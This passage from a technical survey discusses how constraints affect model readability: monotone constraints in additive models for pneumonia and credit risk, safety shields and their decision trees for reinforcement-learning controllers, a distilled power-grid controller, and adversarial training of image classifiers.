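| 70–79 | 300 | 0.40 | **0.36** | **0.30** | **0.32** |
| 80–89 | 200 | 0.30 | **0.36** | **0.30** | **0.32** |
| 90 and over | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.30** | **0.32** |

The score falls from 0.40 to 0.30 at age 80, so the algorithm pools those two groups, which gives (300 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.36. The oldest group's score is still lower, and pooling all three gives 0.30. That is below the 0.35 for patients in their sixties, so the algorithm adds them to the pool, which brings the score to 0.32.

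The curve has gone from five levels to two. Pooling only merges levels, so it cannot add steps for a reader to follow. But it treats the dip as noise and spreads the correction over everyone in the pool, which here raises the score of the oldest patients and lowers the scores of the 700 patients aged 60 to 79. If the dip exists because very old patients got special treatment, there is no reason to think the younger ones are safer than the data show. Raising only the end of the curve, as the team did with GAM Changer for patients over 100, avoids lowering the younger patients' scores.

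InterpretML, a free software library for training additive models, has a function called monotonize that performs isotonic regression. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* applies it to an age curve in one line of code.

### How a correlated input can absorb a forbidden effect

InterpretML can also impose monotone constraints during training, but its developers generally advise against it. In the documentation for its *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* model, they warn that boosting may compensate for a constraint on one input by using another input correlated with it. Caruana gave an extreme case in *Monotone models*, a discussion on the developers' site. If a dataset contains two copies of an input and the constraint covers only one, the model can use the other copy to undo the constraint.

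The same can happen when the inputs are merely similar. Suppose that 10,000 pneumonia patients have two recorded inputs, asthma and whether they use an inhaler, and that deaths in the data depend only on asthma. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity the model adds percentages instead of scores:

| Asthma | Inhaler | Patients | Died | Predicted without constraint | Predicted with constraint in training | Predicted after later edit |
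|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 8,900 | 979 | 11% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| No | Yes | 100 | 11 | 11% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 900 | 45 | 5% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

Without a constraint, the model fits the data exactly, with asthma lowering the risk by 6 points and the inhaler having no effect. If training requires that asthma never lower the risk, the best the algorithm can do is flatten the asthma curve and use the inhaler instead. The model then predicts a risk of 5.6 percent for the 1,000 inhaler users, of whom 56 died, and 10.9 percent for the other 9,000 patients, of whom 984 died.

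This model satisfies the constraint, because asthma never lowers the prediction for patients with the same inhaler use. Yet it still predicts about half the risk of a typical patient for nine in ten asthmatics, and a hospital using it would still tend to send them home. Someone who checks only the asthma curve will conclude that the problem is gone. The model also underestimates the risk of the 100 inhaler users who don't have asthma, which the unconstrained model predicted correctly.

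When the model is edited after training, the algorithm has already put the whole effect in the asthma curve, where a reader can find it. Deleting that curve gives everyone the average risk of 10.4 percent and leaves the inhaler curve flat. The predictions for asthmatics then no longer match their recorded deaths, which is the purpose of the edit.

The later edit works this well only if the unconstrained model puts the whole effect in one curve. Garve generated data in which two inputs mattered equally, added a copy of one, and trained an additive model on all three. The model split the copied input's importance evenly between the original and its copy. If the unconstrained model had split the asthma effect this way, deleting the asthma curve would have left half of the effect in the inhaler curve. An editor therefore has to check correlated inputs too, and GAM Changer helps by showing which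 other characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients.

Garve concluded that correlation causes problems wherever the constraint is applied and that users should deal with it themselves. Another participant noted that checking for correlated inputs is a standard part of data preparation. Both points are fair, but users can check only for correlations they think of. A constraint applied during training can also remove evidence of a problem. If Caruana and colleagues had required in advance that asthma never lower risk, the flat curve would have given them no reason to ask how hospitals treated asthmatics.

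### When the constraint belongs in training

The argument for editing a model after training is weaker when every input needs a constraint, because a forbidden effect is then less able to shift to other inputs. One participant in the discussion worked in a regulated field and needed all inputs to be monotone, and Caruana agreed that constraints during training were best for that. In closing the discussion, the developers still recommended editing after training in almost all cases, with exceptions for investigation and for processes known to be monotone, such as physical systems.

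Pairs of inputs are another reason to impose the constraint during training. The monotonize function changes one input's curve but not the heat maps for pairs, so a prediction can still fall with age if a heat map combines age with another input. InterpretML's documentation advises excluding such heat maps when an input has to be monotone overall. The reader then has fewer graphs to read, but the model may miss a real interaction.

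*Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (Hu, Aramideh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, Monotone GAMI-Tree, that keeps the interactions. It picks the most important pairs of inputs, then trains boosted trees that must obey the constraints and may combine inputs only within those pairs. Next, it groups the leaves by the inputs they depend on and adds them up into curves and heat maps. Finally, it moves any part of a heat map that depends on one input alone into that input's curve, so the heat map shows only the interaction.

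They compared it with the kind of model InterpretML trains, on 15,000 simulated cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two models' AUCs on new cases were 0.670 and 0.668 in one simulation, and both were 0.725 in the other. The constraint did not measurably lower the AUC, though each comparison was a single run and the true relationships were monotone.

The resulting graphs can be confusing, because the guarantee covers the whole model, not each part. One simulation includes the function $x_3 + x_4 + x_3x_4$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its slope in $x_3$ is $1 + x_4$, which is never negative, so the function never falls as $x_3$ grows. But the heat map shows only $x_3x_4$, which does fall as $x_3$ grows whenever $x_4$ is negative. A reader has to add the curve for $x_3$ back in to confirm that the model obeys the constraint. Some of the separate curves in the simulations also had small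 dips.

Additive networks fit a small neural network to each input instead of using trees. Many earlier versions encouraged monotone curves with a penalty, which does not guarantee them because training can allow some violations for a better fit. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, replace the network for each constrained input with a row of adjustable points joined by straight lines. Training must keep each point at least as high as the one before, so the curve cannot fall. For a pair of inputs, they use a grid of points with the same rule along the constrained direction. Every graph that contains the constrained input then obeys the constraint by itself, so readers do not have to add graphs together as they do with Monotone GAMI-Tree. Requiring this of every graph also rules out some models that are monotone overall, including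 the function above if its parts are kept separate.

*dnamite* (2025), a software package for additive networks, offers similar constraints. In its worked example, constraining age and two measures of consciousness, among other inputs, lowered AUC from 0.8521 to 0.8484.

### The cost in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the cost more systematically, using five public datasets on loan defaults and bankruptcies and three boosting programs. Each program trained with and without constraints on the same data, with the same range of settings. The table averages the three programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so a rise means worse predictions:

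| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 2.4 percent would take an AUC of 0.900 to 0.878. The drop in AUC was close to zero on the two biggest datasets. It was largest for the Polish companies, where Koklev constrained almost two-thirds of the inputs and had relatively few cases. The German result is uncertain because the test set had only 300 people. With one program, the constraints appeared to raise AUC there slightly, though this could easily be chance.

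Koklev also reversed every constraint, so that a better credit score, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. With XGBoost, one of the three programs, this increased the average fall in AUC from 0.9 to 8.6 percent, and the fall on Give Me Some Credit from 0.2 to 21.2 percent. Pazzani and colleagues also found that the dementia rules lost accuracy when they reversed the constraints. The size of the loss in Koklev's tests shows that the models could not fully compensate through other inputs. This only partly answers Caruana's objection, because Koklev reversed all the constraints together, which left fewer correlated inputs free to compensate than constraining a single input would.

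### Whether the model becomes simpler

A monotone constraint on separate curves makes each one easier to describe without changing their number, because a reader can summarise a curve that only rises without describing every bump. In Koklev's plots, the constraint removes dips from the effect of late payments in the Taiwan data and small wiggles from the effect of credit scores in the Lending Club data. *Monotonic Constraints*, a worked example from another software library, scikit-learn, shows the same on artificial data, where the constrained model follows the general trend instead of local variations.

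There is less evidence about tree size. Auguste and colleagues printed the first two trees from each of their methods, and the unconstrained trees had more leaves. This is one example, and a boosted model may contain hundreds of trees that nobody would read individually. Koklev did not report model size, and neither study tested its models with readers.

Some rules about direction make an additive model harder to read. Chen and Ye consider a rule comparing two inputs, under which a payment more than 60 days late must always add at least as much risk as one that is 30 to 59 days late. In their example, the first long delay adds 0.3 to the probability of default and the second adds 0.1, while the first short delay adds 0.2 and the second adds 0.1. With a separate curve for each kind of delay, a borrower with one of each gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, while a borrower with two long delays gets 0.4. The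 borrower with one of each could therefore improve their credit rating by letting the short delay become a long one.

In this example, the true risk for one delay of each kind is 0.35, which obeys the rule, but separate curves cannot produce it without getting other cases wrong. The rule requires the long-delay curve to be at least as steep at every point as the short-delay curve is at its steepest. Chen and Ye prove that if the long-delay curve is flat at any point, the short-delay curve must be flat throughout. Curves often flatten because the tenth late payment is less informative about a borrower than the first.

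They solve this by giving the two inputs a joint term, so the reader gets a heat map instead of two curves. With three lengths of delay, the joint term would have three inputs and wouldn't fit on one heat map. Yes-or-no inputs don't need a joint term, because a curve with only two points can't level off. Separate curves also work for a simpler version of the rule, which compares the two kinds of delay only when the borrower has had equal numbers of each.

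### Whether people prefer monotone curves

Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. All seven gave its monotone tool the highest rating. Only the tool for deleting effects scored as high. Two of them already had to remove counterintuitive patterns at work, because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants. A participant in the InterpretML discussion explained that if risk is high at both ends of the debt curve, the lender might have to tell someone that their debt is both too high and too low.

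This is evidence that people who build models want the tool. It doesn't show that doctors or loan applicants trust the edited models more. Wang and colleagues recruited the seven participants from InterpretML's message board. One participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, because that seemed more objective than changing it by hand. Another worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted.

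They also disagreed about which curves should be monotone. In the loan model, people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one arguing that a model should not penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts before changing it.

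## Safety shields and filters around learned controllers

Most of the constraints discussed so far change the model that a person reads. A shield instead limits the model's choices from outside, by listing the actions it may take in each state. Engineers mainly use shields with controllers, which choose a series of actions, such as braking or changing lanes, each of which affects the situation that follows. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. The trained controller is usually a neural network that nobody can read, and the training does not guarantee that it will avoid causing a crash.

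A shield gives people more to read when they try to understand a learned controller. Several research groups have measured how large shields are and how far they can shrink them, but none tested whether people understood a system less well with a shield than without one. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether shields make systems harder to understand.

### How engineers compute a shield

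In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues start by modeling the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. For a car, a state might record its lane, its speed and the distance to the next vehicle. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.

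The risk of a state $s$ is the lowest achievable probability of breaking the safety rule within the next $h$ steps, which assumes that the controller takes the safest available action every time. The risk of an action $a$ is the average risk of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \cdot \text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

A program can compute these values by working backwards. With no steps left, a state has risk 1 if it already breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. With one step left, the program applies the formula to every action and takes the lowest result as the state's risk. It then does the same for two steps, and so on.

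The engineer sets a threshold, and the shield allows every action whose risk does not exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. An action usually takes a robot to a square with a risk of 0.02, but there is a 10 percent chance that the robot slips to a square with a risk of 0.5. The action's risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, so the shield allows it. If the chance of slipping were 20 percent, the risk would be 0.116 and the shield would block the action.

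Rieder and colleagues sort states into four categories. In a safe state, the shield allows every action. In a critical state, it allows only some. In a dangerous state, the system hasn't broken the safety rule yet, but every action exceeds the risk threshold, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state, the system has already broken the rule.

The threshold limits the risk of each action, but the total risk over many actions can be much higher. A robot that keeps repeating an action with a 5 percent chance of a fall will almost certainly fall eventually, even though each attempt is under the 7.5 percent threshold. Risk cannot build up this way if the threshold is zero.

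Engineers can put a shield around a finished controller or use one during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without shields in small grid worlds. In a world with slippery ground and lava, the unshielded controller learned to earn a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. The shielded controllers broke it only a few times. In another world, the shield kept the controller away from an adversary, so the controller could learn its task without having to learn how to escape. A controller trained this way may have no escape strategy of its own, so even if it were readable, it would not show how the system avoids the adversary.

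### Why allowing several actions makes a tree larger

A shield starts out as a huge table with an entry for each state, and engineers often convert it into a decision tree to make it smaller. Each leaf of the tree covers a group of states. If the tree has to reproduce the shield exactly, all the states at a leaf must have the same set of allowed actions.

Strategies that allow several actions in a state are called permissive. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) point out in *dtControl* that the number of different sets of allowed actions can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Five actions can form 31 non-empty sets, whereas a controller that gives one action per state has at most five possible outputs.

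Suppose braking is always safe, keeping the current speed is safe when the next car is more than 5 metres away, and accelerating is safe when it is more than 10 metres away. A tree for the whole shield needs three leaves, because there are three different sets of safe actions. A tree that gives only one safe action per state can consist of a single leaf labelled "brake".

More generally, anyone can turn a shield's tree into a single-action tree by picking one allowed action at each leaf. This adds no nodes, so the smallest safe single-action tree is never larger than the smallest tree for the whole shield. But a badly chosen single-action strategy can need a far larger tree. Ashok and colleagues built these three trees for an adaptive cruise control that must not hit the car in front:

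| What the tree records | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Every safe action | 987 |
| One safe action per state, chosen to keep the tree small | 3 |
| One safe action per state, chosen at random | 382,737 |

Choosing actions at random made the tree enormous because neighbouring states that allowed the same actions were assigned different ones. Small single-action trees are possible because the program can choose safe actions that match across neighbouring states. At each node, Ashok and colleagues' program assigned each state whichever of its allowed actions was most common among all the states there, then looked for the test that best separated the assigned actions.

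For the heating of a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them, a decision tree recording every safe action had 8,648 tests. Choosing one action per state by a simple fixed rule reduced this to 2,703, and choosing actions while building the tree reduced it to 3. The final tree checks the temperature in only two rooms, so its readers could see that the other eight did not need sensors.

The three-node tree for the cruise control was much less useful. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) explain in *dtControl 2.0* that it only slows the car down until it reaches its minimum speed. The car never crashes, but the tree does nothing to keep it close to the car in front, which was the other goal. A shield has to permit enough actions for the learned controller to do its job, and some of the shield's size comes from permitting them.

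### Explaining a highway shield in levels

Rieder and colleagues tried to make permissive shields readable without removing any allowed actions. Their main example is a simulated self-driving car that must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles, with a risk threshold of zero. They wrote each shield as a single tree and also as a set of smaller trees that each explain one situation.

An overview tree first classifies the current state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. If it is critical or dangerous, a local tree shows which actions the shield allows. In the simplest scenario, with two lanes and fixed speeds, the local tree has one test. When a slower vehicle is close in the right lane, a car in the left lane may not move right, and a car in the right lane must move left.

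The program can also explain why the shield blocked a particular action. It assumes that the controller takes the blocked action and then acts as safely as possible, and it lists the most likely ways for this to end in a violation until their combined probability reaches the threshold. In a test on a simulated frozen lake, it showed that a robot moving north from a certain square would have at least an 8 percent chance of falling into a hole, above the threshold of 7.5 percent.

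The table gives the sizes for the highway and for an aircraft that has to stay near the centre line while taxiing. Tree sizes are in nodes:

| Scenario | Entries in the shield's table | Single tree | Overview tree | Average local tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
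| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

With fixed speeds, even the three-lane shield fits in a tree of 18 nodes, which a person could plausibly read. Variable speed causes most of the growth in tree size. With three lanes and variable speed, the single tree has 555 nodes, but someone looking up one situation needs only the 57-node overview and a local tree of about 45 nodes. For the same scenario, the paper's appendix instead gives just under 70 nodes for the overview and an average of 36 for the local trees. Local trees can also differ greatly from the average size. With two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes and all the others are small.

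Splitting the explanation into levels reduces how much someone must read to understand one situation, but not necessarily the total. A binary tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves. If 12 or more of those leaves each need a local tree of about 45 nodes, the levels together have more nodes than the single tree of 555. The levels are therefore more useful to an operator who wants to know why the car just refused to change lanes than to an inspector who has to approve the whole shield.

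The size of the trees also depends on how scattered the dangers are. On frozen lakes of up to 50 by 50 squares, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4 percent of the ice but grew when holes covered about 20 percent, because a square near several holes can be dangerous even if one hole alone would make it only critical.

All these trees explain only the shield, while the controller is still a neural network. A reader can see from them what the car may do, but can predict what it will do only where the shield leaves a single action. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study to future work.

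### Tests that need expert knowledge

These trees would have been larger if each node could only compare one recorded feature with a number. Rieder and colleagues also supplied their own tests, such as one based on how much distance would remain if the car braked now. That test combines both vehicles' speeds, the distance between them, the lane and the 20-metre margin. For the three-lane scenario with variable speed, they say one more test for certain special cases would make the overview drastically smaller, but that writing it would take more detailed knowledge of the problem.

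For the cruise control, Ashok and colleagues replaced the 987-node tree with one of 11 nodes by using tests based on the equations of motion. The smaller tree still allows every safe action. Most of the original nodes were therefore needed because simple comparisons describe braking badly, and the safety rule itself was fairly simple.

These trees are harder to read than their node counts suggest, because a reader has to learn what each test means. In an experiment by Lage and colleagues, new concepts slowed readers far more than extra lines did. An engineer who works with braking distances every day would not have this problem, but a passenger or a judge might. The dtControl 2.0 software lets users partly account for this. If they give complicated tests half the priority of simple ones, the program uses a complicated test only when it separates the states at least twice as well.

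Small trees have helped people who know the system find mistakes. In their 2020 paper, Ashok and colleagues looked at a very small cruise-control tree and noticed that the car slowed down when the car ahead was far away. This made no sense and led them to an error in the model of the environment. The strategy was safe according to that model, so checking it against the same model would not have exposed the error.

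### Pruning without losing safety

People can also make a tree smaller by pruning it, which means merging leaves and removing the test above them. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, studied when this is safe, using a version of the cruise control that must drive as close as it safely can to the car in front. A tree of 2,713 nodes exactly reproduced the full strategy, which was a list of 5,931,154 entries.

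Suppose one leaf of a permissive tree allows only slowing down, and the leaf next to it allows slowing down or keeping the current speed. The program can merge them into one leaf that allows only slowing down, which was safe in both. Merging removes options in some states and adds none, so anything that happens under the pruned strategy could also have happened under the original. If the original never leads to a crash, neither does the pruned one.

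This argument fails for a strategy with one action per state. If one leaf prescribes "slow down" and the next prescribes "keep the current speed", they have no action in common. Merging them would apply one leaf's action to the other leaf's states. That might be safe, but the tree no longer contains the information needed to check. Standard pruning for prediction would choose the more common action, which is unacceptable here because an action that is safe in eight of a leaf's ten states is unsafe in the other two.

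Ashok and colleagues therefore pruned first and optimised afterwards. They pruned the tree of all safe actions, had a learning program find the best strategy among the actions that remained, and wrote that strategy as a new tree without further pruning. The results for three levels of pruning were:

| Pruning | Nodes in the final tree | Accumulated distance to the car in front (lower is better) |
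|---|---|---|
| None | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| Moderate | 1,249 | 4,210 |
| Slightly more | 1,131 | 14,039 |

Moderate pruning cut the tree by more than half but increased the accumulated distance by 60 percent. (The paper's introduction gives the size as 1,247.) Removing another 118 nodes more than tripled the distance, presumably because the pruning removed an action the car needed to stay close. All three versions are safe, but none is small enough to read. Ashok and colleagues also built a 25-node tree for this problem using tests based on the cars' motion, so better tests again improved readability more than pruning did.

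Pruning makes a safety filter stricter, but it can sometimes also make the controller smaller and better. In a model of heating for two rooms, light pruning reduced the tree from 543 to 497 nodes and the cost from 2,096 to 1,989. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the learning program found a better strategy because it had fewer options to search.

The argument for pruning applies to rules about what must never happen, but not to goals such as reaching a destination. Dropping actions could leave a robot able only to stay where it is, which is safe but prevents it from reaching the destination.

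### Better coordinates and merged cells

When a state includes continuous quantities such as position and speed, engineers usually divide the possible values into a grid and compute the allowed actions for each cell. A rectangular grid fits curved boundaries badly, so it needs many small cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, reduced the number by changing the quantities that describe the state. They then converted the shields to decision trees:

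| System | Change of coordinates | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre instead of horizontal and vertical position | 4,913 | 544 |
| Ball that must keep bouncing | Energy instead of height | 940 | 49 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Distance from a fitted curve instead of turning speed | 99 | 32 |

The grid sizes were chosen so that the shields looked similar when plotted. The shields in each pair do not allow exactly the same actions, and their node counts are only roughly comparable.

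Some of the changes are also easier to explain than others. A satellite stays at a constant distance from the centre unless it fires its engines, and a ball in free flight keeps the same energy, so an engineer could easily explain rules about distance or energy. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no such quantity for the pole, so they computed a rough shield, fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the region where both pushes were allowed, and measured the turning speed from that curve. A test on the resulting value is hard to explain except by saying that it makes the tree smaller, so the tree for the pole became shorter but arguably less plausible.

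*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that instead keeps the original coordinates and joins neighbouring cells into larger boxes when they allow the same actions. The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the original. Merging reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes for the bouncing ball, 136,800 to 571 for an electrical circuit that raises voltage, and 40,000 to 60 for a simple travel problem.

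This compression is partly meant to fit shields on small devices, and 2,972 boxes may be few enough for that, but they are far too many for a person to read. Combining the two methods worked better for the bouncing ball, where merging reduced a coarse energy-based grid of 1,300 cells to 79 boxes.

The 2025 program also uses simulation to find where each action can lead, so it can miss rare outcomes. Brorholt and colleagues ran each shield 10,000 times and saw no violations, which is strong statistical evidence but weaker than a proof that covers every state.

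### A readable controller for a power grid

The shields discussed so far surrounded controllers that nobody could read. Whether a filter makes a model less readable is a clearer question when the controller starts as a small tree. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) built such a tree for a simulated electricity network with 14 substations and 20 lines. The tree prevents overloads by changing how equipment is connected inside the substations, choosing from 219 possible actions.

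The researchers first trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. They then recorded its choices whenever at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit, since an operator has little to do when the grid is calm, and fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to those choices. The tree has 199 nodes and a depth of 18. It made the same choice as the neural network in 78.3 percent of test states, and its choice was among the neural network's top three in 99.9 percent.

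The tree is easier to use than its size suggests. One leaf near the top covers 89.6 percent of the recorded cases, so a reader can follow most decisions after a few tests. Most of the smaller leaves near the top share the same action, a change at a different substation.

The tree also performed better than the network it had learned from. In 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59, the neural network in 37, and taking no action in 3. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this was because the network had not finished training and still chose partly at random, while the tree always made the same choice in the same state. A set of 100 larger trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, also completed 59 episodes.

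Yet in one of the episodes it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure, but it reduced the safety margin. A likely weakness is that the tree mostly tests how the equipment is connected, whereas the neural network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may do badly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

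They conclude that a real deployment would need guardrails, such as filters that block certain actions, checks on what would happen if equipment failed, a way to detect uncertainty, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations. They did not build any of these, so their size and their effect on the tree's performance are unknown. A check that simulates the flow of power after each possible switch might not fit in a small tree.

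### Reading two trees or one merged tree

Suppose, though, that a filter can be written as a tree, and that it goes around a controller that is also a tree. The controller's tree has 8 leaves, each with an action. The filter's tree has 18 leaves, each with a set of allowed actions and a replacement to use if the controller's choice is not among them. (The numbers are invented.)

A person can read the two trees in sequence, following the controller's tree to find its choice and then the filter's tree to see whether the system will carry it out. Together, the trees have 8 + 18 = 26 leaves.

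They might instead want a single tree that gives the system's final action. The simplest way to build it is to attach a copy of the filter's tree to every leaf of the controller's tree, which gives 8 × 18 = 144 leaves. In general, two trees with $m$ and $n$ leaves have $m+n$ leaves in total when read in sequence and at most $mn$ when merged.

The merged tree can be much smaller than this. If the filter blocks only acceleration near other cars, the program has to add tests only to the leaves where the controller accelerates. If the controller never outputs a blocked action, the merged tree has only the controller's original 8 leaves.

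But some pairs of trees need all 144 leaves. Suppose the controller alternates between steering left and right across eight bands of one sensor's readings. The filter alternates between forbidding left and forbidding right across 18 bands of another sensor's readings, and it replaces a forbidden move with braking. Crossing into the next band on either sensor always changes what the system does, so the merged tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 144 combinations of bands.

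Merging the controller and the filter into one tree tends to add the most leaves when they test different things, as they probably would on the power grid. The controller there mostly tests connections, and a filter against overloads would have to consider the load on each line. The controller's tree has 100 leaves, so adding an 18-leaf filter would give 118 leaves if the two ran in sequence and up to 1,800 if they were merged.

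Whether a reader needs the merged tree depends on what they want to know. They can predict the system's next action by following one path through each tree. They can check that the car never accelerates near another vehicle by reading only the filter, which is easier than answering the same question without a filter. But they have to combine the two trees to find every situation in which the car brakes, because it may brake either because the controller chose to or because the filter replaced a blocked action with braking. For that question, the filter can make a readable controller much harder to understand, even though both trees are short.

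### Controllers built to be safe and small together

If the controller's own tree were safe, the reader would not have to combine it with a shield. The heating controller with three tests, for example, always takes an action that the original shield allowed, so it needs no separate shield, and its seven nodes account for everything the system does. The cruise control that only slows down has the same advantages but performs badly. Neither result shows how often a controller can be safe, small and good at its task.

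*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a program that searches for such controllers directly. It tries trees in order of size, runs each one in a simulator, and checks whether the run meets a specification, such as reaching a goal while avoiding certain states. It returns the best-performing tree within a size limit, or the smallest of these if several tie. The specification is a constraint in training, because the program never prefers a tree that breaks it to one that meets it.

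The program saves time by skipping trees that would behave identically. Suppose a tree tests whether a reading is at least 1, and the lowest reading that passed this test during the run was 2.3. Raising the cut-off to 2 would not have changed any decision, so the program goes straight to 3. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 100 starting positions, this reduced the number of depth-two trees the program had to try from 2.2 million to 88,000, and the search took just over a second.

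These controllers have a handful of tests, far fewer than most of the shields. But their guarantee is narrower, because it applies only to systems without randomness and to the starting positions that the program tried, whereas a shield covers every state in its model. The tests can use only the cut-offs that the user listed in advance. If the safety rule changes, the user has to repeat the search and read a new tree, while an engineer can replace a shield and keep the controller.

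A search of this kind could directly measure how much a safety rule adds to the size of a controller. The program can prove that no tree within a size limit meets a specification, so a researcher could run it with and without the rule and compare the smallest trees that succeed. Demirović and colleagues did not make this comparison. Search time grows exponentially with the number of tests, so for now the comparison would work only for very small controllers.

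## Image classifiers trained to resist small disturbances

Unlike a shield, a constraint applied during training changes what a neural network learns, so it could make the network itself easier or harder to understand. The most studied example requires an image classifier to give the same answer whenever an image changes by less than a set amount. An ordinary network often lacks this property, and an attacker can make it misclassify an image with high confidence through a change too small for anyone to notice. A safety rule for a car's camera might therefore include this requirement.

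Researchers have compared networks trained with and without the requirement to resist small disturbances, a comparison missing from most of the other cases. Their measures of interpretability are weak, because they judged pictures by eye or estimated what groups of neurons represent.

### Training on the worst disturbance

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss $L$, a measure of error, on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst disturbance within a set distance:

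$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the disturbance and $\varepsilon$ its largest allowed size. The program alternates between searching for the disturbance that raises the loss most and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the disturbed image. It searches by repeatedly moving the image in the direction of higher loss while staying within the limit. This is soft enforcement, because the trained network may still change its answer under some permitted disturbances.

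In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the effect with a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong input equals the label 95 percent of the time. The other inputs are weak. For illustration, suppose there are 10,000 of them, each averaging 0.04 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak input predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of them all has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

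If an attacker can move every input by up to 0.08, the weak inputs average 0.04 in the wrong direction, and the same classifier is almost always wrong. The strong input is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95 percent of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training leads to that second classifier. If the weights are $w_i$, the attacker can lower the score for the correct label by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each unit of weight on a weak input adds 0.04 to the score on average but lets the attacker subtract 0.08. The robustness requirement therefore works like a penalty on the total weight, and it leaves one input to read instead of 10,001. It also lowers accuracy on normal cases by 5 points. No classifier avoids this tradeoff in the example, because any classifier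 that is 99 percent accurate on normal cases is at most 19 percent accurate under attack.

A similar pattern appeared in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost unrelated to the answer, while adversarial training used only a few strongly related ones. An ordinary classifier restricted to a few such pixels was even more robust than the adversarially trained one, so for this simple model, limiting the number of inputs could replace adversarial training as a way to make it robust.

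### What the requirement costs and covers

Real image networks also lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network was 92.2 percent accurate on normal images. Tsipras and colleagues trained others to resist changes of 2, 4 or 8 steps in each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 255:

| Largest change per pixel | Robust network, normal images | Robust network, attacked images | Ordinary network, attacked images |
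|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 steps | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 steps | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training classifiers to resist changes of 8 steps lowered their normal accuracy by 12.6 points, and attacks still succeeded on many images. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

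The formula also covers only the disturbances in the chosen set. Sliding a picture one pixel sideways can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 steps, far outside a limit of 8. Tsipras and colleagues note that others have studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions, and that the right set depends on the application. The formula doesn't guarantee that training against one kind of disturbance protects against another, and they did not test whether it does.

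### Clearer gradients

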